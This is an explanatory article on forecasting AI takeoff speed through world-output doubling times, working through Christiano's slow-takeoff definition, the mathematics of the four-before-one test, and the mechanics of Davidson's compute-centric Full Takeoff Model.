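# Estimating the probability that world output doubles slowly before it doubles fast under transformative AI

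## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often use world economic growth to describe how abruptly those effects might arrive. They usually ask whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a simulation of this in 2023. The four-year doubling came first in 74% of simulated futures when he assumed that advanced AI is hard to build and comes later, and in 49% when he assumed that it is easier to build and comes sooner.

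Davidson explained his reasoning in a long draft, the *Takeoff speeds report*, and named the simulation the Full Takeoff Model. In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the research institute Epoch AI introduces a public version, which it programmed and ran for him. Both percentages depend on several definitions, the simplest of which concern economic growth.

### World output and doubling times

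World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the value of the final goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it. Davidson uses world output to gauge AI's effect because it tends to rise with technology and military power. He also expects growth to stay steady or slow if AI does not advance much further, so he would attribute most of any large acceleration to AI unless there were another obvious cause.

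A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. If output grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 9% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 19% | 4 | 5.7 |
| 41% | 2 | 32 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

The world is now in the top row. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and at that rate output doubles about three times in a lifetime. At 19% growth, it doubles in four years.

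### Slow takeoff as Christiano defined it

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed comparing a four-year doubling of world output with a one-year doubling. "Takeoff" is the field's word for AI's transition from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, by which he meant world output "doubling over some 4 year interval before it doubles over any 1 year interval". AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reproduces the fuller wording, which requires the four-year doubling to be complete before the one-year doubling starts. Without that condition, almost any history would qualify, because output normally at least doubles over a four-year period that includes a one-year doubling. Christiano also predicted that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

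What Christiano called slow takeoff includes growth about six times as fast as today's. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier reserved "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, and called one lasting months or years "moderate". Much of what Christiano called slow would have been moderate for Bostrom.

Christiano wanted to capture a disagreement about the period before anyone builds very powerful AI. He thought that weaker systems would already have changed the world radically by then. He argued that a worse version of a technology tends to come first because it is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A four-year doubling is how these weaker systems would show up in world output. It represents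 a few years in which AI has clearly begun to transform the economy but has not yet transformed it beyond recognition.

People who expected a fast takeoff doubted the second step. Christiano thought their best argument was the comparison of chimpanzees with humans. A chimpanzee's brain is fairly similar to a human's, yet chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. If the AI that precedes very powerful AI is like a chimpanzee, it will barely affect world output. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas developers will make their weaker systems as useful as they can. This answer has some force, but it leaves open how useful developers can make a system that still lacks some important ability.

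The two views require different preparations. If Christiano is right, governments and companies will make decisions about the most powerful AI in a world already in upheaval. If the other view is right, the world will still look much like it does now when they make those decisions, except that somebody will be about to gain an enormous advantage.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists several things that people stand to lose if takeoff is fast. They would have less time to react to "warning shots", meaning clear early evidence that AI is dangerous or about to transform the world, and fewer of them would be paying attention. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Progress would also have less time to spread from the leading developer to its rivals,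 making it more likely that one company or state could dominate the rest. Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country that holds it can probably impose its will on all the others.

A slow takeoff poses its own problem for planners, because weaker AI would have several years to change international politics or the balance between attack and defence in computer security. A detailed plan made today may not fit the world that results.

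### Transformative AI, full automation and timelines

Davidson defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance by making the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Ten times today's rate is roughly 30% a year, which doubles output in a little over two and a half years. That is much faster than the four-year doubling but slower than the one-year doubling.

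Full automation is the point at which AI could readily perform every cognitive task in the economy and the world has enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people who now perform them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not turning the wrench. "Readily" means that organisations would find the switch profitable and could finish the necessary engineering and reorganisation within a year if they made it a priority. When Davidson refers to AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, he weights each task by what people earned in total for doing it in 2020, so a well-paid task that millions perform counts for far more than a rare one.

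The condition about computing power matters because one very able AI system is not enough to automate an economy. If AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough chips to run a single copy, nearly everyone would still be working.

Nobody knows when full automation will come, so forecasters describe their expectations with a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each year in which a stated level of AI might arrive and the remainder to the distant future or never. They often summarise it by its median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. These distributions can shift quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI good enough for a company to prefer it to all its human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Shortly before, the most bullish member of the group had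 given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano also now expects very rapid progress very soon.

Forecasts of this kind are comparable only if they concern the same level of AI. AI that replaces AI researchers could come well before AI that can do every cognitive task in the economy. Davidson's framework gave a median year of 2043 for the second level. Someone who now expects that level much sooner has reason to pay more attention to the 49% than to the 74%.

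### What a simulated probability means

The Full Takeoff Model has dozens of inputs whose values nobody knows, such as how much computing power it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task. For each uncertain input, Davidson chose a range of possible values and a probability for each part of the range. The computer draws one value for every input, calculates the resulting path of world output, and checks whether a four-year doubling ends before the first one-year doubling begins. It then repeats this with new draws, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The probability is the share of paths that pass the check, so 74% means that 74 of every 100 paths passed.

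Drawing more paths reduces only the error that comes from chance. A thousand draws can estimate a share like 74% to within about three percentage points. More draws don't correct for a range that Davidson set in the wrong place, or for a force in the real economy that he left out, because the same mistake affects every path. No one can check such a probability against a record either, the way a weather service can count how often rain followed a forecast of 70%, because the world will go through this transition at most once.

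Davidson adjusted the model's output to form his own estimate of the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The middle 80% of simulated values ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. He used his judgment to widen this range to 0.3 to 20 years, to allow for sudden breakthroughs and for delays that the model leaves out. The 74% and the 49% come straight from the simulation, without this adjustment.

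### Capability and economic effect

AI can improve at one speed and change the economy at another. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson calls the first speed "capabilities takeoff speed" and the second "impact takeoff speed". If regulators and cautious managers let very capable AI into most workplaces only gradually, over decades, output grows slowly even though AI improves quickly. Output can also accelerate more sharply than capability, for example if businesses adopt each new generation of AI faster than the one before.

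In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guessed that about three years would separate AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that businesses would take longer, about ten years, to actually go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, provided that the AI does what people want.

So far, measured AI capability has doubled much faster than world output. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. It finds that the length of task AI completes half the time has doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At its present pace, world output takes roughly ninety times as long to double. The two measures are not comparable, and a task that is twice as long need not be worth twice as much. Still,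 world output has grown about 3% a year, close to its recent average, while task length has risen steeply.

Some people expect the gap to last until the end. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about Christiano's essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. If he is right, world output will not double in four years before then, and nobody will get any warning from economic statistics.

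Christiano's definition concerns AI's economic effect, but Davidson thinks his model is more reliable on AI's capabilities. The model's calculation of world output leaves out various delays between developing AI and using it, so his two percentages apply to a world where people use AI for work almost as soon as it can do that work.

Davidson also disputes what Christiano's argument establishes. If somewhat worse AI always precedes better AI, then progress is continuous, but the worse AI might come a year before the better one or only a second before it. Suppose that AI went smoothly from its 2023 abilities to full human ability in a month. World output could then go from doubling in 24 years to doubling in one year, with nothing in between. Even assuming continuous progress, Davidson gave about a 15% probability to AI going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under a year. In *Continuous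 doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper suggest that progress could be this fast because a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce by 100,000.

In a reply to the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano treated world output as the sum of what people produce and what AI produces, as if either could do the other's work perfectly. Suppose human output grows at 3% a year and AI output triples every year. If each starts a year at 100, total output doubles that year, from 200 to 403. Four years before that year began, AI produced about 1 and people about 89, a total of 90. This is a slow takeoff because output had already more than doubled over those four years, before it doubled in one.

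If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, just as smoothly, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people do. Total output rises from 112.5 to 228 in that year, after growing by just 27% over the previous four years. The takeoff is fast even though AI output grew by the same factor every year.

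## How a path of world output passes or fails the test

To run the four-before-one test on a path of world output, a programmer has to write it as an inequality. Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of output at time t, with time in years. Every doubling adds the same amount to y, namely ln 2 or about 0.693, whatever level output starts from. A one-year doubling begins at time s if y(s + 1) − y(s) is at least ln 2. Let t1 be the earliest time at which one begins. The path passes if output doubled over some four-year window that ended by t1:

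y(u + 4) − y(u) ≥ ln 2, for some u with u + 4 ≤ t1

The eight-before-two test has the same form, but the window is eight years and t2, the start of the first two-year doubling, replaces t1.

If growth never slows before t1, only the four-year window ending at t1 needs to be checked. Output grows at least as much in that window as in any earlier one, so if it did not double then, it did not double in any earlier window. The path passes if output grew by an average of at least about 19% a year over those four years, because four years at that rate make a doubling. For eight-before-two, the threshold is about 9% a year over the eight years before t2.

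Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the same idea in terms of successive doubling times. In one of his examples, output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1. The doubling before the one-year doubling took two years, so the path easily passes four-before-one. It only just passes eight-before-two, because the doubling before the two-year one took exactly eight years. Davidson calls takeoff fast when one doubling takes at least four times as long as the next, and slow when it takes at most twice as long. Ratios between two and four fall in a middle band, which the four-before-one test does not have.

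### Why the four years must end before the fast year begins

A path on which growth jumps from 3% to 100% overnight fails badly, because output grows by only 13% in the four years before t1, the start of the first one-year doubling. If the four-year window could run to the end of that doubling, even this path would pass.

Forecasting questions do not always follow this rule. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires in its title only that the eight-year doubling finish before the two-year doubling finishes. Taken literally, almost any path with steady growth and then a sudden two-year doubling would qualify, because an eight-year window that closes a day before the two-year doubling ends would contain nearly all of that doubling. If forecasters use yearly figures, the eight-year window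 can still include the first of the two fast years.

Yearly figures also make the four-before-one test slightly easier to pass. In yearly figures, the first one-year doubling may appear to begin some months after it really did. If growth is accelerating, the four years before that later date contain more growth than the four years before the true start. A path close to the boundary can therefore pass on yearly figures even though it fails when output is tracked continuously.

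### A growth rate that climbs in a straight line

A path may need little time to pass the test, as a simple case shows. World output grows at 3% a year until time 0, and then its growth rate rises by a constant amount, a, each year. The growth rate here is the slope of y, which is 0.0296 when output grows 3% a year and 0.693 when it grows 100% a year.

Because the rate climbs in a straight line, its average over the year that starts at t1 equals its value in the middle of that year. For output to double in that year, 0.0296 + a(t1 + ½) must equal 0.693, which gives

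a = 0.664 / (t1 + ½)

Over the four years before t1, the original 3% growth contributes 4 × 0.0296 = 0.118. If the climb began within those four years, it contributes a further a × t1² / 2, the area of a triangle with base t1 and height a × t1. The path passes if the two together reach 0.693. Substituting the expression for a turns this condition into

t1² − 1.73 t1 − 0.87 ≥ 0

which holds when t1 is at least 2.14. A climb of about 2.1 years is therefore long enough.

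On the borderline path, world output grows by 17% in the first year of the climb and by 50% in the second. The first one-year doubling begins about seven weeks later. Davidson also measures takeoff by how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year, which is about six months on this path. Christiano's definition still counts the path as a slow takeoff. Someone who hears that takeoff will probably be slow might therefore expect a decade to adapt and get only about two years, even if the forecast is correct.

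The same steps for eight-before-two give a = 0.317 / (t2 + 1) and the condition t2² − 2.88 t2 − 2.88 ≥ 0, so the climb must last at least 3.7 years before the first two-year doubling starts. On the path that barely passes this test, the first one-year doubling starts later, about 9.3 years after the climb begins. The comparable minimum for the first test is 2.1 years.

Many paths fall between the two. If the climb to the first one-year doubling takes five years, output grows almost fivefold in the last four of those years, so the path easily passes four-before-one. It fails eight-before-two because output grows by only 49% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling.

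Some paths, though, pass the eight-before-two test and fail the four-before-one test. If output grew at 9.5% a year for a decade and growth then jumped straight to 100% a year, an eight-year doubling would finish before the first two-year doubling began, but no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling. To pass either test, a path needs an intermediate stage of growth at about the right speed, and that speed differs between the two tests.

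### Adding AI output to human output

The straight-line climb does not explain why growth accelerates. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* offered a reason to expect very little warning. If one part of the economy runs on AI and grows much faster than the rest, it will hardly affect total output until it is nearly as large as the rest, and by then AI may be about to transform everything. Christiano's reply adds AI output to human output, so we can calculate how fast AI output can grow before the path fails the test.

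Suppose human output grows by 3% a year and AI output grows by a factor k every year. At t1 people produce 1 unit a year and AI produces r units. A year later people produce 1.03 and AI produces k × r. Total output has doubled if 1.03 + kr = 2(1 + r), so

r = 0.97 / (k − 2)

The faster AI output grows, the smaller AI's share of the economy is when the first one-year doubling begins, at t1. Four years earlier, human output was 0.89 of its level at t1 and AI output was almost zero. For total output to have doubled by t1, AI output must have reached about four-fifths of human output. The formula gives that ratio, r, when k is about 3.2.

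| Growth of AI output per year | AI output at t1, as a share of human output | World output at t1, as a multiple of its level four years earlier | Four-before-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2.5 | 194% | 3.1 | passes |
| ×3 | 97% | 2.2 | passes |
| ×4 | 49% | 1.7 | fails |
| ×6 | 24% | 1.4 | fails |

Christiano put the limit at roughly three, which is almost exactly right if human output does not grow. A limit of 3.2 means the path passes if AI output takes longer than about seven months to double. In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano guessed that AI would take about a year to double its impact when its output matches that of people, which is slow enough to pass easily. But in the comment on the post, he thought the output of general AI systems was then growing more than threefold a year. If nothing else mattered, that pace would put the world close to the boundary or beyond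 it. He wrote that nearly all of the fast takeoffs he still considered likely were also close to the boundary.

The result depends mainly on how much AI output grows during the fast year. Its growth in earlier years hardly matters, because AI output four years before t1 is tiny in any case. Suppose that AI output doubled every year until it was a third of human output, and then grew fivefold in a single year. Total output would double in that year after growing by less than half over the previous four, so the path would fail even though AI output had grown moderately for a long time.

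Eight-before-two is much stricter in this model. It requires AI output to grow by a factor of less than about 1.9 a year, but total output can double in one year only if AI output more than doubles. So with a constant k, no path that includes a one-year doubling can pass eight-before-two. Christiano predicted that the world would pass both tests, so his prediction depends on something the model leaves out by simply adding AI output to the rest of output.

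### When people and AI need each other

The additive model treats people and AI as interchangeable, or "perfect substitutes". (Christiano's comment at one point calls this the "perfect complements" model, evidently by mistake.) But a programmer with an AI assistant may produce more than the two would in total if they worked separately. Economists call this complementarity, and it was the first reason Christiano gave for expecting a slower takeoff than the additive model implies.

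A small change to the model shows the size of the effect. Let H be what people would produce alone and A what AI would produce alone, and suppose that working together adds a bonus, making total output H + A + ½√(HA). At k = 4, where the path clearly failed under simple addition, output now slightly more than doubles in the four years before t1, so the path just passes. If the bonus is four times as large, the path passes until k reaches about 6.6, and it also passes eight-before-two if k is below about 2.9.

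The bonus has this effect because it starts to raise output while AI is still weak. When AI alone could produce only a hundredth of what people produce, √(HA) is already a tenth of human output. More of the total growth therefore happens before the fast year. These bonuses are illustrations, since nobody has measured how large the real one would be for AI that can do most cognitive work. Davidson's model handles complementarity with a different formula, in which scarce tasks can also hold output down.

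Christiano expected at least some complementarity because AI and people would be good at tasks of different lengths. If AI handles work that takes an hour and people handle projects that take months, each needs the other. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would be enough for an unambiguously slow takeoff. He also saw plausible arguments for low complementarity, because a firm may gain a lot by removing people from a process completely.

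One person who replied to him thought complementarity so low that forecasters could ignore it, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that if part of a job stays slow, speeding up the rest helps only so much. The reply did not spell out the argument, but presumably it is that most of the gain would come at the very end, when AI no longer needs anyone. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person still does the other 10%, the job goes at most ten times as fast. Once AI does the whole job, it may go thousands of times as fast.

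Amdahl's law limits what partial automation can achieve, but the limits are high compared with the single doubling this test requires. Making every job in the economy ten times as fast would double output more than three times. Even if AI did only half of each job and people spent the time they saved on the other half, output could double. Amdahl's law supports a fast takeoff only if AI goes from doing a small part of most jobs to doing all of them in well under four years, or if businesses fail to use it in between. The reply relies on one of these conditions without any argument for it.

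Christiano named several other forces that would slow takeoff, all of which lower k in the additive model. Factories and computers take time to build, and AI research needs computers for its experiments, so doubling the number of researchers does not double the progress. Twice as many people also rarely do the same work twice as fast, because they get in each other's way. Part of AI's rapid growth has come from rising investment, which cannot keep multiplying once companies spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

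Other forces raise k when it matters most. Few people work on improving AI, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI output went into AI research, progress could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The value of extra AI systems could rise too. Christiano thought adding copies of the AI of that time was worth little, but adding copies of later AI would eventually be worth at least as much as adding workers.

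Christiano thought the most important unknown was how much revenue general AI systems would earn before AI transforms the economy. If they earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. If they earned only tens or hundreds of billions, the outcome would depend on how accountants valued speculative investments in AI. This agrees with the arithmetic above, which shows that a path passes only if AI output reaches about four-fifths of human output before the fast year. In a world economy of roughly a hundred trillion dollars, that means tens of trillions. If revenue is still in the hundreds of billions when output starts to double every year, the path could pass only because of complementarity or a very generous valuation of AI research.

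### One-off jumps, recoveries and paths without a fast year

In the examples so far, growth only accelerates. When growth can also fall, the test gives some odd results, because a single early window can determine whether a path passes or fails, regardless of what happens later.

Suppose that AI raises output once and growth then returns to normal. If output rises by 90% in one year and by 3% in each of the next three, it more than doubles in four years without doubling in any single year. The path would pass even if growth then stayed at 3% for thirty years and jumped to 100%. If the first rise had been 100%, the path would have failed. Neither result has much to do with how much warning people had of the later acceleration.

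A one-off rise is a serious possibility in Davidson's model. He explains in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report* that unlimited cognitive work would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. If that rise happened within a year, the path would fail the test. If it were spread evenly over six years, output would grow 26% a year, producing a four-year doubling but no one-year doubling.

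Recovery from a disaster could also decide the result, regardless of what AI did later. If a war halved world output, a one-year recovery would count as a one-year doubling and the path would fail, while a four-year recovery would make it pass. AI Impacts found a milder case in its historical data. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, but it had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so AI Impacts suggests treating that doubling as a different kind of case.

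The remedy is to measure growth from the previous peak. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others bet on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. They compare each quarter with the highest level reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count until output per person exceeds its old peak by at least 15%. The Metaculus question *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130% of* (2020) likewise uses the highest level from any previous year. The equivalent rule for the four-before-one test would require output at the end of a window to be at least twice the highest level it had reached by the window's start.

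In practice, this rule would matter only if a crash destroyed close to half of world output, because only then could the recovery look like a doubling. Kose, Lee and Sugawara (2026), in *Global Economic Prospects*, describe the recovery from the 2020 recession as the strongest after any global recession since 1960. Yet five years into it, world output per person was only 10% above its 2019 level.

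Paths on which output never doubles in a year are harder to deal with, because t1 does not exist. One commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* accidentally described such a path by supposing that AI output doubles every year until it takes world output from $100 trillion to $200 trillion in 2033. But if AI output only doubles each year and human output grows more slowly, growth in total output approaches 100% a year without ever reaching it.

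On the natural reading of the definition, a path with a four-year doubling and no one-year doubling passes, since nothing faster came first. A path with neither doubling does not pass, but it would be strange to call it a fast takeoff. The share of paths that don't pass can therefore be larger than the share with a fast takeoff. Suppose that out of 100 simulated paths, 50 have a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, 25 have a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling, 15 have only a four-year doubling, and 10 have neither. Then 65% pass, 25% have a fast takeoff, and 10% do neither. Among the 75 paths with a one-year doubling, 67% pass. So when Davidson reports that 49% of paths pass, the other 51% need not all be fast takeoffs.

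Forecasters seem to have had trouble with the same point. On Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), they gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling would come first. On the same site, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020) asked only whether any four-year doubling would happen before 2050, and forecasters gave that a 43% chance. Both questions were due to close in 2050, and by that date the first outcome cannot be more likely than the second, because it includes a four-year doubling. Either many forecasters set aside futures in which output never doubles quickly, or the two answers contradict each other.

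Some paths of world output end abruptly, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of sudden extinction. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that if an AI "consuming and transforming the solar system" within days counts as a one-year doubling, he would be happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come first. If it does not count, his scenario contains neither doubling, and the test does not classify it as a fast takeoff.

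## How the Full Takeoff Model produces a path of world output

The Full Takeoff Model produces each path of world output by repeating one calculation over many time steps. Each step starts with a stock of chips, a level of algorithmic efficiency, and a stock of buildings and machinery. The program uses these to calculate which tasks AI can do and how much the world produces. Part of that output pays for more chips, more research and larger training runs, which determine the starting values for the next step. The published code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, takes its inputs from a spreadsheet, so anyone who disagrees with Davidson's values can replace them and run it again.

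### Effective compute and the tasks AI can do

Developers train an AI system by having chips carry out a huge number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so Davidson combines the two in a quantity called effective compute. It is the number of operations that would have given the same result with the algorithms of 2020. For the largest training run in the world,

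effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of the three factors, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs when the rates are continuously compounded, as Davidson's are. In one example in the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two factors at 40% each. Effective compute therefore grows at 110% a year, which means it triples every year and grows a millionfold in about 13 years.

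Effective compute then determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. As a best guess, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumes that 10³² operations are enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. The second figure, the training requirement, is based on Cotra's median estimate of 10³⁵ for transformative AI, which came from comparisons with brains and other biological systems. Davidson multiplied that estimate by ten because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to build.

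He calls the ratio between the two figures, ten thousand, the effective FLOP gap. He thinks anything from ten to a hundred million is plausible. If the training requirement is fixed, a wider gap means AI starts doing a substantial share of tasks earlier and then takes longer to become able to do the rest.

Davidson also needed a rule for shares of tasks other than 20% and 100%. Measured in powers of ten, he made the distance from 1% to 20% half as long as the distance from 20% to 100%, which puts 1% at 10³⁰ operations in the best guess. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore unlocks more tasks than the one before. He would have preferred the first distance to be at least as long as the second. But if the training requirement for 100% of tasks were only 10³⁰ operations, and the requirement for 20% were still ten thousand times smaller, 1% of tasks would then require only 10²²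 operations. Developers had already passed 10²⁴ by 2022, so AI should by then have been able to earn far more than $500 billion a year, but its actual revenues were much smaller.

The program counts a task as automated only if the world also has enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Davidson's central estimate is that AI needs 10¹⁷ operations a second to match one person at the most demanding tasks, and a hundredth of that for the easiest fifth of tasks.

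In the best-guess scenario, computing power is rarely the obstacle. A four-month training run (about ten million seconds) of 10³⁶ operations requires hardware that performs 10²⁹ operations a second, and that hardware could then run a trillion AI workers.

With a low training requirement of 10³¹ operations, roughly the median in the simulations that gave 49%, the same arithmetic yields only ten million AI workers. Davidson counts each as equal to six people in producing goods and services, because AI does not sleep or take time off (a factor of three) and he expects it to be better motivated (a factor of two). Even if the world had ten times as much hardware as the training run used, AI could replace only about 600 million people. Full automation would require more chips or better algorithms.

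### How automation raises output

Once the program has the list of automated tasks, it calculates output. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions of the same general form, one each for goods and services, chip research and software research. Each is a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", which means that a single number describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If every cognitive task has equal weight and takes the same computing power, the function for goods and services comes in two parts. The first combines people and AI into cognitive output, N:

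N = [ (1 − x) · (L / (1 − x))^ρ + x · (C / x)^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

The second combines cognitive output with capital to give world output, Y:

Y = A · [ α · K^σ + (1 − α) · N^σ ]^(1/σ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated.
- L is the number of human workers, who divide their time evenly among the tasks that remain.
- C is the effective compute that runs AI, expressed as the number of workers it can replace.
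- K is physical capital, such as machines, buildings and equipment.
- A is total factor productivity, meaning everything else that lets the same inputs produce more, chiefly technology.
- α is the share of output that goes to capital at the start, which Davidson sets at one half.
- ρ describes how easily one cognitive task substitutes for another, and σ how easily cognitive work substitutes for capital.

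L, K, N and Y are all multiples of their starting levels. The important parameter for automation is ρ. If ρ = 1, N is L + C, which is Christiano's additive model of people and AI. As ρ falls, output depends more on whichever tasks get the least work. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which means abundant AI helps a good deal but cannot fully make up for a shortage of people on the tasks it can't do.

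The effect of automating a share x of tasks then lies between two limits. At the lower limit, AI produces exactly as much per task as people do. The workers it has freed move to the remaining tasks, so every remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour, AI matches that on its own tasks, and cognitive output rises by the same factor. At the upper limit, AI does its own tasks in unlimited quantity, and only the human tasks hold output back. Because ρ is negative, the AI term in the first equation shrinks to zero as C grows, which leaves

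N = L / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.5, the exponent is 3.

| Share of cognitive tasks automated | Smallest gain, 1/(1 − x) | Largest gain, 1/(1 − x)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | ×1.25 | ×1.95 |
| 50% | ×2 | ×8 |
| 75% | ×4 | ×64 |

The amount of AI the world can run determines where output falls between these limits. Suppose AI has automated half of all tasks. If it produces ten times as much per task as people do, cognitive output is 4.6 times its starting level. If it produces a hundred times as much, cognitive output is 6.6 times its starting level, so most of the possible gain comes well before AI is unlimited.

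The largest gains also come late. Automating the first 20% of tasks doubles cognitive output at most about once. Going from 20% to 50% can double it twice more, and going from 50% to 75% another three times. Even if the share of automated tasks rose by the same amount every year, output would accelerate. In the model, the share also rises faster over time, because each tenfold increase in effective compute unlocks more tasks and the tenfold increases come closer together.

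These multiples apply to the whole economy only if capital grows as fast as cognitive output. If capital stayed fixed and σ were also −0.5, automating half of all tasks would raise world output by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.2.

Even the smallest gain depends on displaced workers finding other work immediately. If AI takes over half of all tasks but only matches what people used to produce, and the displaced workers stay idle, output does not rise. Davidson lists this instant reallocation among the model's limitations. He thinks this limitation matters less when AI takes over parts of many jobs than when it takes over whole occupations, because workers who keep part of their job can spend more time on it.

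### Reinvestment and research

World output feeds back into AI. Part of it becomes new capital, as in any growth model, and part buys chips, which add to the existing stock. When growth in world output rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. Davidson considers this assumption cautious, since companies would probably direct AI towards making chips before most other things.

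The rest of the feedback comes from research, which raises the efficiency of algorithms and the number of operations a dollar buys. Davidson models both with semi-endogenous growth, in which progress depends on the total research done so far and each further improvement takes more work than the last. In his version, the technology doubles r times every time cumulative research doubles.

For chips, r is about 5. The *Takeoff speeds report* derives it from the price of graphics processors, the chips most often used for AI. Between 2006 and 2022, operations per dollar grew at 28% a year while cumulative spending on chip research grew at 5.4%, a ratio of 5.2. The ratio was 7.1 over 1970–2008, so returns seem to have fallen. With r at 5.2, operations per dollar double each time cumulative research spending rises by about 14%.

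For software, r is 1.25, so a doubling requires 74% more cumulative research. The evidence for this figure is much weaker. In image recognition, the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months while research inputs grew by perhaps 20% a year, which implies an r of about 2.5. Davidson halved that estimate because researchers get quick feedback on an image-recognition benchmark, and he expected slower progress towards something nobody had built before.

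This matters because, if AI does all software research and the stock of chips is fixed, software progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Each time algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. At r = 1.25, the next doubling takes 1.74 times as much work, so twice as many researchers finish it in 87% of the time the last one took. The doublings keep getting shorter, which Davidson calls a software singularity. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress slows down unless the world keeps adding chips.

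A singularity of this kind need not be abrupt. If the first doubling takes a year and each of the next takes 87% as long, the fifth still takes about seven months. The full model also weakens the feedback. Davidson lowers r towards zero as software and chips approach their physical limits, and he assumes that software research needs computing power for experiments, which more AI researchers cannot replace. Chip research similarly needs laboratories and equipment. A better chip design helps only after factories have produced the new chips, whereas better software can run on every existing chip immediately.

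AI begins to affect research before it does most of the work. In a simpler version of the equations with no penalty for scarce tasks, once AI performs about 25% of research tasks, it adds more to research than growing human investment does. For spending on chips, which depends on the whole economy, that share is about 45%. With the penalty, both shares would be somewhat higher. Davidson also assumes that research is slightly easier to automate than other work, so by the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already do 40% of those in AI research.

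### The "wake-up"

Investment in AI speeds up at a point Davidson calls the "wake-up", when governments and companies realise what advanced AI could be worth. His best guess is that this happens when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers earn roughly half of it, so 6% of their tasks would be worth around $3 trillion a year. When he wrote, investment in AI software and chips was in the tens of billions of dollars.

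After the wake-up, spending on chip research grows at 17% a year instead of 4%, and human effort on software research grows at 25% instead of 20%. World spending on chips doubles about every three years. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run grows fastest, increasing tenfold in about three years until it reaches a limit of around 10%.

Davidson described these rates as wild guesses based on weakly relevant evidence. For chip production, he looked at how fast countries expanded munitions output in the Second World War (mostly 20% to 45% a year) and how fast revenue had grown at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer (14% to 29%). He also considered how long it takes to build a chip factory, which suggested 14% to 35%. He drew a rough range from each, lowered the munitions range because chips are harder to make, and averaged the midpoints to get 22%.

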